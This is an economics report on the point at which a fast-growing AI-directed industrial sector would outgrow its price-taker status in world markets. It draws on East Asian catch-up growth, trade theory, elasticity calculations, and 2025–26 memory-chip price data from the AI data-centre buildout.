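# When an AI-directed industrial sector stops being small relative to the human world economy

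## The question and what "small" means

An AI-directed industrial sector would consist of the factories, mines, power plants, robots and data centres whose production AI systems plan and run, whoever owns them. None exists yet on a large scale. Some economists and AI forecasters expect one to form once AI and robots can do the work of people, and to grow much faster than any national economy ever has. Such rapid, self-reinforcing growth is usually called an industrial explosion. The outside economy is all production, saving and spending outside the sector.

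In its first years, the sector would be a very small part of the world economy. Being small would let it buy machine tools, copper and electricity at the going price, raise money from investors who have plenty of other savings to place, and sell to customers who hardly notice the extra supply. If it keeps doubling, it will eventually reach a crossover, the point at which the outside economy can no longer supply it, fund it or buy from it on roughly unchanged terms. Where that point lies depends a good deal on what "small" means.

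### The argument

An industrial explosion needs machines that can make machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. The factories reproduce as a group, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself.

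A shortage of labour has kept ordinary industry from compounding in this way. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that nobody can manufacture new workers. Extra factories today would have no one to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Robots would remove that obstacle. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

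Most economists expect much less from AI, a few percentage points of extra growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts on growth after full automation, treats that forecast as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen. This reading seems fair. If the economists are right about automation, the sector will stay small.

Even if they are wrong, the sector starts from very little. By Forethought's count, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025, and the latest doubling of the world's stock of all robots had taken six years. The machine tools needed to build more are also scarce, as Binder notes. So the young sector cannot make most of what it needs, but it can buy it, like a poor country that has opened itself to trade.

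Catch-up growth is the fast growth of a poorer economy that adopts technology and buys equipment already available elsewhere. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the examples of China and Japan, which grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century because they could adopt techniques that others had worked hard to discover. Like a catch-up country, an AI-directed sector would have access to a world market far larger than itself. But a catch-up country usually has workers to spare and lacks both techniques and equipment, whereas the AI-directed sector would have the techniques, lack the equipment, and in time build its own workers.

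Economists call a participant of that size a price-taker, meaning it can buy or sell more without noticeably changing the price. How large it can grow before this stops being true depends on elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded for a 1% change in price. If a 1% rise in the price of electrical transformers increases the quantity supplied by 0.5%, the supply elasticity is 0.5. A buyer who adds 0.01% to demand would then raise the price by about 0.02%, and one who adds 10% would raise it by about 20%, assuming no other buyer cuts back.

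While the sector is a price-taker, it can get inputs, buyers and funds from outside. AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of the coming years, includes all three. In its account of 2028, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in special economic zones where an AI acts as central planner, and displaced workers move there for very high pay. Some of the new factories make consumer goods, while most keep building more factories.

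In the same scenario, the zones' economy would double in about a year if they were truly autonomous. It doubles faster because the zones can trade with the existing human economy. This faster growth lasts until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to obtain its own raw materials and energy.

This claim is fairly modest. The sector loses a supplement to its growth but can still copy itself. Its planners also anticipate the change, and by then they have built huge numbers of mining robots and solar panels to meet demand that the older economy could never have met. Binder is more confident still, and holds that an autonomous sector needs neither human labour nor any input from the unautomated economy. If so, the crossover removes only the extra speed that trade provided.

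The threshold is the weaker part. AI 2027 places the change at the point where the sector is as large as the human economy, but gives no reason why suppliers such as machine-tool makers could keep up until then. A sector might strain supply in one market when it is 2% of world output, yet still be amply supplied by another at 30%. Whether this is likely depends on which measure of size one uses.

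### Three measures of size

The most familiar measure is the sector's share of world output at current prices. This is the value the sector adds in a year (its sales minus its purchases from other producers) divided by the value added worldwide. It is the natural measure for comparisons with the world's incomes and savings, which are also measured at current prices.

A second measure is the share of physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours, or numbers of machines. These have no common unit, so combining them requires either valuing everything at a fixed year's prices or choosing one quantity to represent the whole. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production as probably the best single proxy for the size of an economy, since making anything takes energy. Binder also measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, reasoning that an industrial explosion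 would upend the prices used for the conversion. Binder argues that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, regardless of what it sells for.

The third measure is the sector's share of a particular market, which determines whether it is a price-taker there. This share can be much larger than the other two, because a sector that reinvests nearly everything buys an unusual mix of goods. Machinery makes up about 1.1% of American output today. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it makes up 17.1% of the output of an automated economy growing as fast as possible with all output reinvested.

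As a rough calculation, suppose the world makes machinery in the American proportion, and a sector with 0.5% of world output uses machinery in the maximum-growth proportion and buys all of it from outside. The sector would need machinery worth 17.1% of 0.5%, or a little under 0.09% of world output, which is nearly 8% of all the machinery the world makes. At 5% of world output it would need more than three-quarters, so it would have to make most of its own machinery long before then. These figures are only indicative. The series warns against taking these dollar shares too literally, since relative prices would shift as the economy's composition changed, and the world probably makes more machinery for its size than the United States does. But even if the true share at the start were half as large, about 4%, the sector would be a noticeable buyer of machinery while still looking negligible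 in the world accounts.

A sector may also buy more in a year than it produces simply because outside investors are still building it up. A factory under construction buys steel and cranes but sells nothing.

When the sector's products get cheaper, its output grows more slowly in money terms than in physical terms. Machines that make machines lower the cost of machines, and selling a growing volume of goods usually requires lower prices. Suppose the sector's physical output doubles every year while the price of its products, relative to other goods, falls by a quarter. The value of its output then grows by half each year, since 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. After eight years the sector produces 256 times as many goods as at the start, and they are worth about 26 times as much.

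The outside economy's share, measured in money, also holds up because human services such as childcare or live singing become expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call cost disease. Even if robots made almost all physical goods, humans could still account for a large share of GDP, because people would pay each other a lot for the things they still wanted from people.

Prices may move the other way early on. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at first, raising the prices of physical goods for a time. A sector that made and owned such goods would then look larger when measured in money than in tonnes. The price rises would also be a sign that the sector had already stopped being small in those markets.

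### How fast the share rises

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a steady growth rate. AI 2027 puts it at about twenty years for the modern world economy, and Forethought puts it at about thirty for countries in recent history. This report assumes that the outside economy grows 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years and falls between those two estimates. Several estimates of the doubling time for an autonomous sector are about one year.

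Let the sector begin at 0.5% of world output. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world GDP, so this is equivalent to 2% of the American economy. It is easiest to follow the ratio of the sector to everything else, which starts at 0.5/99.5, or about 0.005. Each year the sector doubles and the rest grows by 3%, so the ratio rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or 1.94. A share of 5% means a ratio of 5/95, a share of 20% a ratio of 20/80, and a share of 50% a ratio of one. The number of years needed to reach a given ratio R is

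years = ln(R / 0.005025) / ln(1.94)

which gives about 3.5 years for 5%, 5.9 years for 20% and 8.0 years for 50%. The table repeats the sum for other doubling times, with the same start and the same 3% growth outside.

| Sector's doubling time | Years to 5% | Years to 20% | Years to 50% | Gap between 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
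| 2 years | 7.4 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 years | 16.3 | 27.2 | 36.8 | 10.8 |
| 10 years | 59 | 98 | 133 | 39 |

If the sector doubles every year, an analyst who thinks it stops being small at 5% of world output and one who thinks it does so at 20% will disagree about the date by little more than two years. A fourfold increase in share takes somewhat longer at higher levels, such as 2.9 years from 12.5% to 50%, because the sector is by then a large part of the total it is measured against. The starting share also has only a modest effect, since a sector that starts at 0.1% instead of 0.5% reaches each threshold about 2.4 years later.

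The gap grows in proportion to the doubling time, and faster than that at very slow growth rates, because the outside economy's own growth then offsets much of the sector's. The bottom row is close to what countries have experienced. AI 2027 notes that especially fast developers such as China have sometimes doubled their economies in less than a decade. At a ten-year doubling time, the same disagreement about the threshold shifts the date by almost forty years. The effort worth spending on the exact threshold therefore depends on the growth rate. If the sector doubles every year, an error of a factor of four shifts the date by about as much as a delay in a large construction programme.

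These dates apply to shares of money only if prices stay constant. In the earlier example, the sector's products become a quarter cheaper each year. After eight years, the sector would account for half of world output at the old prices but about 9% at current prices, and it would take about fourteen years to reach half at current prices. Two people who agreed on the threshold and the growth of physical output could therefore place the crossover six years apart if one counted goods and the other counted money.

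The calculations also assume a fixed doubling time, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before improving technology doubled their growth rate. Going from 0.5% to 50% takes about eight doublings, so the later ones could happen much faster than the table allows. A sector can also grow by taking over existing plants. AI 2027 compares the buildout to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Each plant that comes under AI direction enlarges the sector and shrinks the outside economy. The crossover itself could slow growth, however. If more expensive inputs, fewer buyers or scarcer funds slow the sector once it has reached 5%, it will reach 20% and 50% later than a steady doubling implies.

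## How small catch-up economies used world markets, and at what size this became harder

The closest precedent for an AI-directed sector that starts with a tiny share of the world economy is the growth of East Asian exporters after 1960. South Korea's goods exports grew from about $33 million in 1960 to about $835 million in 1970, doubling roughly every two years. In 1970 the country still supplied less than 0.3% of the world's goods exports, and foreign customers and rival producers had hardly had to adjust.

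### Why trade speeds up accumulation

A poor country that wants to industrialise is short of capital, meaning equipment and buildings. Cai, Ravikumar and Riezman credit Lewis and Rostow, two development economists of the 1950s, with observing that the amount of capital limits how many workers industry can employ.

A closed economy has to make its own equipment, usually inefficiently. Suppose its workshops use a dollar's worth of labour and materials to make machines that would sell for 40 cents abroad. Once the country opens to trade, it can use the same resources to sew shirts, sell them for a dollar and buy a dollar's worth of foreign machines. This gives it two and a half times as much equipment for the same saving. The country keeps the whole gain only if it is too small to affect world prices. If its exports lowered the price of shirts, or its orders raised the price of machines, part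 of the gain would go to foreigners.

Economists disagree about what started this process in East Asia. Some credit exports. Others argue that a domestic investment boom came first, and that exports grew because the country had to pay for the foreign machines the boom required. But in both accounts, the country exchanged simple goods for machines at prices it barely affected.

Cheap machines would not have been enough if each additional machine had earned much less than the one before. This usually happens in a closed economy that saves a lot, because the same workers get more and more equipment and each addition raises output by less. Trade postpones the problem by letting the country change what it makes.

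Suppose a country has 100 workers, who can make clothing or steel. At world prices, a clothing factory uses $10,000 of equipment per worker and a steelworks uses $50,000. With $1 million of equipment, everyone makes clothing. If the country saves until it has $3 million, 50 workers can move to steelworks with $2.5 million of equipment, while the other 50 stay in clothing with $500,000. The country's capital has tripled, but equipment per worker within each industry has not changed, so a dollar of equipment still earns what it used to. The country exports its surplus steel and imports the clothing it no longer makes. Without trade, the surplus would lower the price of steel.

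Ventura (2005), in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, calls this shift between industries structural transformation. In a trading economy it replaces "factor deepening", in which every industry has to use more of whatever the country has in abundance. The shift ends once the country in the example has $5 million of equipment, because all its workers are then in steel. Any further equipment has to go to workers who already have plenty, so returns at home start to fall, even if the country is still tiny. A country with a wider range of industries to move into can postpone this.

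### What holds for one country fails for the world

*Growth and Interdependence* (Ventura, 1997) used this mechanism to explain how a few export-oriented economies in East Asia could grow at unprecedented rates. The paper combines two standard pieces of theory, the Ramsey growth model and factor price equalisation. In the Ramsey model, households decide how much to save by weighing consumption now against consumption later. Factor price equalisation is the result that trade in goods can bring wages and returns to capital into line across countries, even if no worker or machine crosses a border. Ventura uses a weak form, which allows wages to differ where workers differ in productivity.

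The argument is easiest to follow in a simplified version from Acemoglu, in *Advanced Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides. Every country assembles its final output from two traded goods, one made only with capital and the other only with labour. Let K be a country's capital, L its number of workers and A their productivity. If the country is closed, a unit of capital earns

R = f′(K / AL)

where f′ is the extra output from one more unit of capital per effective worker. It falls as K rises. If the country is small and trades freely, a unit of capital earns

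R = p

where p is the world price of the capital-intensive good. The country's own capital has dropped out of the formula, so it can save and invest for years without lowering its own return.

The price p still has to come from somewhere. World supply and demand determine it, and in equilibrium

p = f′(world K / world AL)

This is the closed-economy formula with world totals in place of national ones. One small country accumulating capital hardly changes world K, but when all countries accumulate together, p falls for all of them. None can avoid this by exporting more capital-intensive goods, because every other country is trying to do the same. Ventura later restated this as diminishing returns becoming global instead of local.

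Between these extremes, the effect on the return to capital grows gradually with the economy's size. Suppose output takes the standard Cobb-Douglas form, in which capital receives a constant share of income, and that this share is the conventional one third. If an economy owns a fraction s of the world's capital and doubles its own stock, it multiplies the world's stock by 1 + s. If nobody else invests and the number of workers stays the same, the return to capital is multiplied by (1 + s) to the power of −2/3.

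| Share of world capital before doubling | Fall in the return to capital |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 37% |

These numbers show no threshold. Each doubling adds a larger loss than the last, but the loss is still very small for an economy with 5% of the world's capital. The calculation is optimistic because the model assumes that all the world's producers can adjust at once. When an economy expands its steel industry, steelmakers elsewhere have to move into other work, and the model assumes this happens instantly and without opposition.

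The result also limits what can be inferred from the East Asian record. Ventura argues that savings and education should mainly explain why one country outgrows another, while diminishing returns and market size should mainly explain why world growth speeds up or slows down. South Korea's ability to multiply its capital without a collapse in returns is therefore evidence about small economies, but poor evidence that the whole world could do the same.

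The theory has known weaknesses. Ventura accepts that wages differ widely around the world and that returns to capital probably do too, so trade has not fully equalised either. Bajona and Kehoe (2006), in *Trade, Growth, and Convergence in a Dynamic Heckscher-Ohlin Model*, show that equal returns in one period need not last into the next. In their model, countries that differ only in their starting capital may converge or drift apart, depending on how easily buyers substitute one traded good for another. The simple version of the theory also assumes that a good such as steel is the same wherever it is made. If each country makes distinct goods, an exporter can depress its own prices while its share of world trade is still small.

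Foreign lending could in principle speed up growth further. In another of Acemoglu's models, a small country can borrow as much as it likes at the world interest rate, so if a disaster destroys part of its capital, it can immediately replace the loss with foreign funds. Real capital markets have not worked like that. Acemoglu cites an estimate by Feldstein and Horioka that, among rich countries, an extra dollar of national saving went with about 90 cents of extra investment at home. With free lending, the figure should have been close to zero. The result is disputed, but it suggests that countries have mostly had to finance their own investment. In the theory, trade in goods is enough to keep the return to capital up without foreign lending.

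### The shares at which resistance appeared

The table gives the size of four economies when they ran into clear resistance from prices or governments. Shares of output and exports are calculated in current dollars, and all figures are approximate.

| Economy and date | World output | World goods exports | Position in a key market | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1977 | 0.5% | 0.9% | With Taiwan, over half of the shoes the United States imported | Negotiated limits on shoe shipments to the United States |
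| Taiwan, 1977 | 0.3% | 0.8% | With South Korea, over half of the shoes the United States imported | Negotiated limits on shoe shipments to the United States |
| South Korea, 1988 | 1% | 2% | 5% of US goods imports | US Treasury accusation of currency manipulation |
| Taiwan, 1988 | 0.6% | 2% | 6% of US goods imports | US Treasury accusation of currency manipulation |
| Japan, 1981 | 10% | 7–8% | A fifth of US car sales | Cap of 1.68 million cars a year to the United States |
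| Japan, 1985–86 | 11–14% | 9–10% | Most of the world's memory chips | Agreement among five governments to weaken the dollar; US–Japan chip agreement |
| China, 2004–05 | 4–5% | 6–7% | A quarter of world clothing exports; a third of iron ore imports | New US and EU clothing limits; 71.5% rise in the contract price of iron ore |
| China, 2024–26 | 17% | 15% | About 70% of the electric cars made worldwide | 100% US tariff and extra EU duties on electric cars; agreed limit on hybrids to the EU |

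A country's share of a particular market predicts trade disputes better than its share of world output. South Korea and Taiwan met resistance to their shoe exports when neither economy exceeded about half a per cent of world output, while Japan's share was about twenty times larger when it accepted the cap on cars. In the narrower market for cotton textiles, Japan had agreed to limit its exports to the United States as early as 1957, when it had about 3% of world output. In most of these cases, the exporter's share of the market was between a fifth and three-quarters.

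Even that share matters less when the importing country has no competing producers. In the early 1980s, Japan made nearly all the video recorders that Americans bought, and the United States, which had no makers of its own to protect, left the trade alone. The European Community did have makers, and it negotiated a limit on Japanese recorders in 1983. So most of the table shows when an exporter began to hurt rival producers with political influence, not when it ran out of customers. Americans still wanted Korean shoes and Japanese cars at the going price, so their government had to step in to keep those imports out.

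Iron ore is the table's clearest example of a buyer ceasing to be a price-taker. Chinese steelmakers wanted more ore than existing mines could supply, and the price jumped. China had less than 5% of world output at the time, but its share of this input market was about one-third.

The selection also exaggerates the resistance, because it consists of disputes and omits the many goods these economies sold without opposition. The limits did not stop anyone's growth. They usually capped the number of cars or pairs of shoes, so exporters switched to more expensive models. Japanese carmakers also built factories in the United States. South Korea's economy kept growing at about 8% a year in the decade after the shoe agreement.

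Newcomers also benefited when older exporters left a market. Japanese firms gave up cheap clothing as wages rose, which left room for South Korea and Taiwan, and China later took over much of their trade in clothing and shoes. An exporter that expands into a market others are leaving can gain a large share of it without adding much to total supply.

### China and the International Monetary Fund

China is the only catch-up economy whose size the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has described as the obstacle to export-led growth. In October 2024, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that China's exports were "no more a minor factor in global trade", according to The News International's *IMF's Georgieva says Beijing can no longer rely on exports for growth*. In economists' terms, China was no longer small. In December 2025 she went further and called the country "simply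 too big to generate much (more) growth from exports", according to Dawn's *IMF chief urges China to curb exports, boost consumption* (2025). The IMF's own account of the event, *2025 China Article IV Consultation Press Conference* (2025), includes the same point and a warning that continued export-led growth would increase trade tensions.

The IMF repeated this advice in February 2026, when its directors said that moving to consumption-led growth should be China's overarching priority and its staff complained of "adverse spillovers to trading partners" (Los Angeles Times, *IMF says China's economic model is hurting the global economy*, 2026). In July, the IMF's Julie Kozack again called for a shift from exports to domestic consumption (IANS, *IMF Urges China to Shift from Exports to Domestic Consumption*, 2026).

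The larger an economy is relative to the world, the more foreign demand it needs to grow through net exports (exports minus imports). Georgieva put the contribution of net exports to China's 5% growth in 2025 at 1.1 percentage points. China produces about 17% of world output, so foreigners had to increase their net purchases from it by nearly 0.2% of world output. If output in the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, that takes up about 7.5% of the increase. The same 1.1-point contribution for South Korea in 1977 would have taken up about 0.2% of the increase.

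China's current trade surplus can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. Its goods exports exceeded its goods imports by a record $1.2 trillion in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 the surplus was $1.04 trillion, a month ahead of the previous year, according to The Straits Times' *China's trade surplus soars past US$1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026). More than $310 billion of that ten-month surplus came from trade with the European Union and about $266.5 billion from trade with the United States, according to ABC News' *China's trade surplus surpasses $1 trillion for a 2nd straight year* (2026), an Associated Press report.

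The current account is a broader measure that adds services and investment income. The IMF estimated that surplus at 3.3% of China's GDP for 2025, more than double the forecast it made the year before last, and the Los Angeles Times also reports a Bloomberg calculation of 3.7%. Either figure amounts to about 0.6% of world output. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect the surplus to reach almost 1% of world output within a few years, a level they say no country has ever reached. The IMF instead expects it to fall to 2.2% of China's GDP by 2030.

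China now reports a current account surplus of about 4% of GDP. Setser, a trade economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this figure is too low. In *The World Should Not Ignore China's Undervalued Currency* (2026), he raises it to about 6% by correcting for a surge in gold imports and for investment income that he considers misreported.

China's exports were 35.2% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is too big to grow through exports. Analysts expected the growth to continue. Much of the demand came from the worldwide construction of AI data centres, and the value of semiconductor exports more than doubled. Evidently, an exporter with about 15% of world trade can still grow very fast when its customers are in an investment boom. But these figures measure value, so part of the increase in semiconductors may reflect higher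 prices rather than more chips. Macquarie's analysts said the outlook depended on how long the AI boom lasts.

China's goods have also become cheaper relative to its trading partners', because its inflation has been lower and the exchange rate has not made up the difference. IMF staff estimated that the yuan was about 16% undervalued, and Setser's adjusted figures imply 30 to 35%. This is roughly what one would expect if China had outgrown its markets and had to cut prices to keep expanding. But it is not proof, because weak spending at home has held down Chinese prices, and state banks have kept the yuan from strengthening by buying foreign currency. China's representative at the IMF rejected the criticism and attributed the export growth mainly to competitiveness and innovation, along with early orders from customers trying to avoid American tariffs.

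The IMF's complaint is also partly about trade surpluses, and an AI-directed sector might not run one. If it spent everything it earned on outside machines and materials, it would have no surplus, and while investors were still funding its construction, it would buy more than it sold. It would then avoid the charge of draining demand from its trading partners, but they could still restrict particular imports from it, as the United States limited shoe imports from South Korea when South Korea still had a trade deficit.

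### How far the analogy goes

The economies in the table grew at 7 to 10% a year in their fast decades. This gave mines, machine makers and competing factories a long time to respond. The figures below compare those rates with yearly doubling, again assuming that the outside economy grows 3% a year.

| Growth of the newcomer | Size after 3 years | Size after 10 years | Years from 0.5% to 5% of world output |
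|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 1.2 times | 2 times | 62 |
| 10% a year | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 36 |
| Doubling every year | 8 times | 1,024 times | 3.5 |

A large factory takes a few years to build, and a new mine often takes more than ten. If a supplier started building a plant when a catch-up country placed its orders, that country's economy would be only somewhat larger by the time the plant opened. But if a sector doubles every year, a supplier could start a plant sized for today's orders and finish it three years later, when orders were eight times as large. China's share of world output rose from about 4% in 2001 to about 17% in 2024. At constant prices, a sector that doubles every year would make the same rise in about 2.4 years.

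Where the difficulty lies in expanding supply quickly, the historical shares therefore overstate how large a faster-growing buyer can become before it meets the same difficulty. If a buyer with 10% of a market increases its purchases by 8% in a year, it adds 0.8% to total demand. A buyer that doubles its purchases adds the same amount with only 0.8% of the market. In 2004, China's iron ore imports grew by about 40%, which added roughly a tenth to world trade in ore, and the large price rise followed. A buyer that doubled its orders in a year would need only a 10% share to add as much, compared with China's third. The comparison is crude, since mining companies in 2004 had little spare capacity after years of low prices.

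South Korean exports in the 1960s grew at close to the rate forecasters expect of an AI-directed sector, but world markets absorbed them easily because the amounts were so small. The strain on suppliers comes from the extra quantity they have to provide each year, which depends on both the growth rate and the share of the market.

Governments may be slower to respond than suppliers. Japanese cars' share of American sales roughly doubled in the second half of the 1970s before the two countries agreed on a cap. An ordinary American anti-dumping case takes about a year, and a sector that doubles yearly would be twice as large by the end of it. The sector might also face few trade barriers if it sold mainly within the country where it was built. So the order of events in the table could reverse, with shortages of machines and materials coming before organised political resistance.

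Historical growth rates also give little evidence of how large an economy can get before its size slows its growth. Japan's growth fell from about 10% a year in the 1960s to about 4% in the following two decades, but by then it had already adopted much of the technology available abroad and had few farm workers left to move into factories. It would probably have slowed even with unlimited world markets. An AI-directed sector would not depend in the same way on a fixed stock of foreign techniques, so it might keep growing fast for longer and reach the limits of its markets with less warning.

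Labour is the other large difference. In Ventura's account, the return to capital eventually falls because the world accumulates machines faster than workers. A sector that builds robots as well as other machines increases both capital, K, and effective labour, AL. If the two rise in proportion, nothing in the model makes the return fall, even once the sector is larger than the rest of the world economy. The remaining limits would come from inputs the sector cannot yet produce or expand for itself, such as ore from existing mines and specialised machine tools.

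## Buying inputs: when purchases raise prices

A buyer with a small share of world output can still push up the price of one input, as Chinese demand did for iron ore in 2004. An AI-directed sector would buy hundreds of inputs, and it would become a large buyer of some long before others. How much its orders raise a price depends on their size relative to the market and on how readily suppliers produce more and other customers buy less.

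### How an extra order raises the price

Suppose manufacturers sell 100 machines a year at a steady price, and a new buyer wants 10. There are not enough machines at the old price, so the price rises. Manufacturers then make a few more machines, and some existing customers buy fewer. The price stops rising once the increase in production and the drop in other customers' purchases total 10 machines.

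Let q be the new purchases as a fraction of the market, and x the resulting percentage rise in price. Call the manufacturers' supply elasticity e_supply and the other buyers' demand elasticity e_demand, written as a positive number. Output rises by e_supply × x and other purchases fall by e_demand × x. Together these must equal q, so

x = q / (e_supply + e_demand)

In the short run, a factory can add shifts but not buildings, and customers cannot easily change their plans, so the elasticities of supply and demand are both low. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, a new buyer who wants 10% of current output raises the price by 10% / 0.5, or 20%. For every 100 machines previously sold, manufacturers make four more and other customers buy six fewer, so 60% of the machines the new buyer gets would otherwise have gone to other customers.

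With enough time, manufacturers build new factories and customers find substitutes. If the elasticity of supply rises to 2 and that of demand to 0.8, the same order raises the price by less than 4%, and about 70% of the machines come from added production.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. If the two elasticities stay constant as the price moves, an exact calculation gives the results below, with the original price set at 1.

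| New purchases as a share of the original market | Price in the short run | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.004 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.17 |
| 100% | 8.4 | 1.34 |

In the short run, large orders raise prices disproportionately because other customers have already cut back, so each further price increase frees fewer machines. In the long run, even an order as large as the whole original market raises the price by only about a third. Much of the disagreement about whether scarce inputs would hold back an industrial explosion is therefore about how long the short run lasts.

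### What the market looks like to a large buyer

The same reasoning gives the supply elasticity that a particular buyer faces, meaning the percentage by which it can increase its own purchases if it pays 1% more. Let s be its share of the market. When the price of machines rises 1%, manufacturers increase total output by e_supply per cent. The other buyers, who take a share of 1 − s, cut back by e_demand per cent. All the machines this frees go to the buyer, whose own purchases are a fraction s of the total. So the elasticity it faces is

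(e_supply + (1 − s) × e_demand) / s

With the short-run values, a buyer with 1% of the market faces an elasticity of about 50, so increasing its purchases by 10% raises the price by only 0.2%. A buyer with half the market faces an elasticity of 0.7, so the same 10% increase raises the price by about 14%. With the long-run values, the two elasticities are 279 and 4.8.

A large buyer also pays the higher price on everything it would have bought anyway. Suppose it buys 50 of the 100 machines at $1 million each. To get a 51st, it has to push the price up by nearly 3%, which adds about $1.4 million to the cost of the first 50. Including that increase, the extra machine costs it about $2.4 million. For the buyer with 1% of the market, an extra machine costs only 2% more than the going price.

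One way to put a number on "small" is to say that a buyer is small if an extra unit costs it at most 10% more than the going price. Its market share can then be at most about 5% with the short-run elasticities and 26% with the long-run ones. The 10% cut-off is arbitrary. For a sector that doubles every year, the limit would be closer to 5%, because its suppliers would still be responding to one doubling when the next arrived.

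Ownership also affects how a large buyer behaves. If four rival companies each buy an eighth of the machines, an extra machine costs the company that buys it about 27% more than the going price. That figure leaves out the higher prices the other three then pay, which the buyer ignores. A single planner buying the same half of the market would count those higher prices too, so it would have more reason to buy fewer machines or make its own.

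### The size of the present AI buildout

Companies are now building data centres, chip factories and power plants for AI, and this buildout shows how suppliers respond to a very fast-growing buyer with a lot of money. It is not an AI-directed sector, because people own and direct the facilities, decide what to order, and make and install nearly all of it. It is therefore no evidence of how well AI could run a factory.

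Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, or roughly 0.35% of world output. The market research firm TrendForce expects major cloud providers' capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026). If that rate applied to these four companies, they would spend about $810 billion, close to 0.7% of world output. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but the total leaves out Chinese firms and smaller American ones. Spending on AI is probably between 0.5% and 1% of world output.

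The companies' spending is growing faster than the amount of equipment they are getting. TrendForce estimates that memory chips alone will take 47% of the cloud providers' capital spending in 2026, after very steep price rises. As a rough illustration, suppose the providers paid three times the 2025 price for memory on average. At 2025 prices, the four companies' purchases would have cost about $560 billion instead of $810 billion. By that measure, their purchases would have grown by about 36%, while their spending nearly doubled.

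TrendForce forecasts that total capital spending will rise another 50% in 2027 and that memory will take 68% of it. For every $100 that the providers spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but $102 of that would go to memory, the scarce input, up from $47. The amount left for everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from $53 to $48 even though the total budget had grown by half.

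### Memory chips

The market for DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a processor is working on, was small before the boom. Makers sold $41.4 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). At an annual rate, that is about 0.14% of world output. A buyer spending about $8 billion a year, or 0.007% of world output, would have made up 5% of this market.

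Prices rose sharply in the following quarter, as cloud providers ordered memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. The contract price of ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). It rose another 93 to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). Together, these increases nearly tripled the price in six months.

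The price of a standard DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Total DRAM revenue in the third quarter was almost five times its level a year earlier, but makers shipped only about 4% more bits of DRAM than in the second quarter.

Figures for NAND flash give a rough estimate of supply elasticity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, shipments grew 14% and revenue grew almost 400%, according to Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno*. The average price per bit therefore rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level. If the price increase alone caused the growth in shipments, the supply elasticity was about 0.09.

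The true value could be lower, since makers fit more bits onto each wafer every year regardless of price. It could also be higher, because part of the rise in the average price comes from a shift towards expensive data-centre drives.

Other buyers did not cut back much either, relative to the price increase. TechRadar puts the fall in phone and PC shipments at about 20%, while the standard DRAM chip became 5.5 times as expensive. This implies a demand elasticity of about 0.13, or somewhat more if each device also contains less memory.

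These estimates are crude and mix two kinds of chip, but they add up to 0.22, less than half the 0.5 in the short-run example above. With elasticities this low, new orders equal to about 35% of the original market would multiply the price by five.

The displaced buyers have mostly been makers of consumer electronics. In March 2026, the memory maker Micron warned that shortages of memory and other constraints could reduce PC and smartphone sales by a low double-digit percentage that year, according to Blocks and Files' *Micron's massive memory money making machine* (2026). The warning was too mild. Even Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, reported an operating loss in its mobile and network division while its memory business earned record profits.

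PC brands are also giving consumers less storage in mainstream models, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*, which reports TrendForce's outlook for the fourth quarter. TrendForce expects demand for data-centre flash drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026. If total flash output grows by 14%, as it did in the year to the third quarter, and those drives already used more than 17.5% of it, other buyers will get less.

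Servers of all kinds will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026). AI accounts for only part of that, but server buyers together are far past the 5% limit and probably past the 26% limit too.

The simple formulas assume every buyer pays the same price, but buyers of memory have paid different prices. Long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. North American cloud providers signed multi-year agreements of this kind and then ordered more.

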